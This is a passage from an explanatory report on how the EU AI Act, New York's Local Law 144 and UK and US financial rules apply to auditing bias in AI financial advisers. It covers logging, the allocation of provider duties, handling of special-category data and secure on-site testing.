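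Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The amendment doesn't specify whether a new round of fine-tuning or a different embedder is a significant change. Either can substantially change a system's advice, so a bank that relied on the exemption would have reason to keep test results from before and after each update.

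### Duties on data and logs

Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. Documents that a search supplies after training do not clearly belong to any of these three kinds of data. The cautious leaflet could therefore fall outside the data rules, although the Act's other requirements would still oblige the provider to manage the risk the leaflet creates.

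High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor their operation, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article gives a detailed list of what to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. It does not mention retrieved documents, their order, or temperature. A regulator could argue that traceability requires logging them, but a company could also record little and argue that it complied.

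Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Six months is short for retirement advice, because a client who discovers ten years later that her savings are too small may find no record of the material used to advise her.

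### When several companies build one adviser

Suppose one company supplies a general-purpose model, a bank fine-tunes it to assess loan applicants, and a publisher supplies documents. The EU AI Act puts most duties on the provider of the finished system. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The bank would be the provider here because it gave a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose. It would still be the provider if it had only written new instructions for the model instead of fine-tuning it.

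Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a general-purpose model, which brings separate duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. A bank that trains a small adapter would fall far below that.

The bank can't examine the first company's model without help. Under the European Union's amendment, when a company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A supplier could put that condition in its terms, and the bank would then only be able to ask the model questions and read its answers.

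A second rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with those who supply its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs. Whether a publisher's documents count as a "component" or "service" is debatable, so the bank would be wise to name them in the contract. The amendment also made breaches of both rules punishable by fines.

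Even with good contracts, each company might correctly report that its own part behaved as specified, even if the whole system is biased. In the earlier factorial example, 4 of the 11 points came from retrieval and fine-tuning acting together, and neither supplier could have found them alone. The bank has to be responsible for testing the assembled system because it is the only one of the three companies that can.

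### Rules in the United States and United Kingdom

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people in each category of sex and race or ethnicity, and divides by the rate for the most-selected category:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

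If a tool selects 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark. This output audit doesn't match applicants on their qualifications, so a ratio below 1 is not the same as an advice gap. The law also gives the auditor no right to inspect documents or decoding settings.

Colorado passed a much broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, covering decisions about jobs, loans, health care and other services. In 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026 to gain time for revisions, so the 2024 text may not match what the state requires now.

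Financial regulators mostly apply rules written before language models became common. Under its Consumer Duty, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. This expectation comes closest to requiring firms to measure bias in advice, although the duty doesn't prescribe matched pairs or component tests.

In the United States, investment advisers must act in their clients' best interest even when software writes the advice, and they must keep many of their records for five years. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded them in 2024 that its existing rules also cover generative AI. A firm could comply with a rule requiring suitable advice for each client and still advise women and men differently.

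The outside auditors promised under the White House accord of September 2026 may not fill this gap. A commitment to hire an auditor doesn't settle what the auditor examines, and one hired to check a developer's safety controls could finish without ever comparing the advice two clients receive. The terms of the audit would have to include bias. Even then, an audit of the developer's model would not cover the documents and fine-tuning that a bank adds later.

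### Privacy, trade secrets and secure testing

Complete logs of financial or medical advice would contain much of what clients most want to keep private. Matched-pair tests reduce this problem because their clients are invented, so an operator can keep everything about the test requests and less about real ones. For example, it could record document versions and settings for every request but delete real clients' conversations sooner. However, nobody could then fully reconstruct the conversation behind an old complaint.

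Tests with invented clients can't show whether real Black and White customers receive different advice. To find that out, an auditor has to know or estimate the customers' race. European data protection law treats race, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories, but not gender, so a gender audit faces fewer obstacles.

Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, lets providers and deployers use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Companies may use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. They may not let other parties have access to it, which makes it hard to give the data to an outside auditor, or even to show it to one.

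Secure on-site testing is a possible compromise. The auditor writes the analysis, the company's staff run it on the company's own computers, and the company releases only totals. Totals for small groups can still reveal something about individuals, so the company might withhold results for groups of fewer than 20. The auditor also needs a way to check that the staff ran the right analysis on the right data, such as planting invented records with a known gap and seeing whether the totals reflect it.

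A similar arrangement can protect trade secrets. The model's supplier could run the base and fine-tuned versions itself and let the auditor question both, without handing over the weights. An auditor of retirement advice needs only the probabilities of a few answers, such as "50 percent", "60 percent" and "70 percent", though suppliers may still worry that a rival could use token probabilities to copy a model. The auditor should keep the test questions secret until the test begins, or the company could tune the system to pass them.

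Companies can object that this is a lot of access to demand when an output audit already measures what clients receive. The objection is reasonable for a small firm whose adviser shows no gap in a large matched-pair test, although a later change of settings or parts could still expose a hidden gap. A proportionate approach would start with the output audit and require operators to keep logs from the beginning, because a retrieval log that was never written cannot be recovered. Access to the components can be granted later, and auditors would need it if a gap appeared or the operator changed a part.

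European regulators have a version of this staged access. Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems, for documentation held under the AI Act. The authority must obtain it from the company if necessary. This right covers information that companies create or keep under the Act, so its value will depend on how much the logging rules turn out to require.
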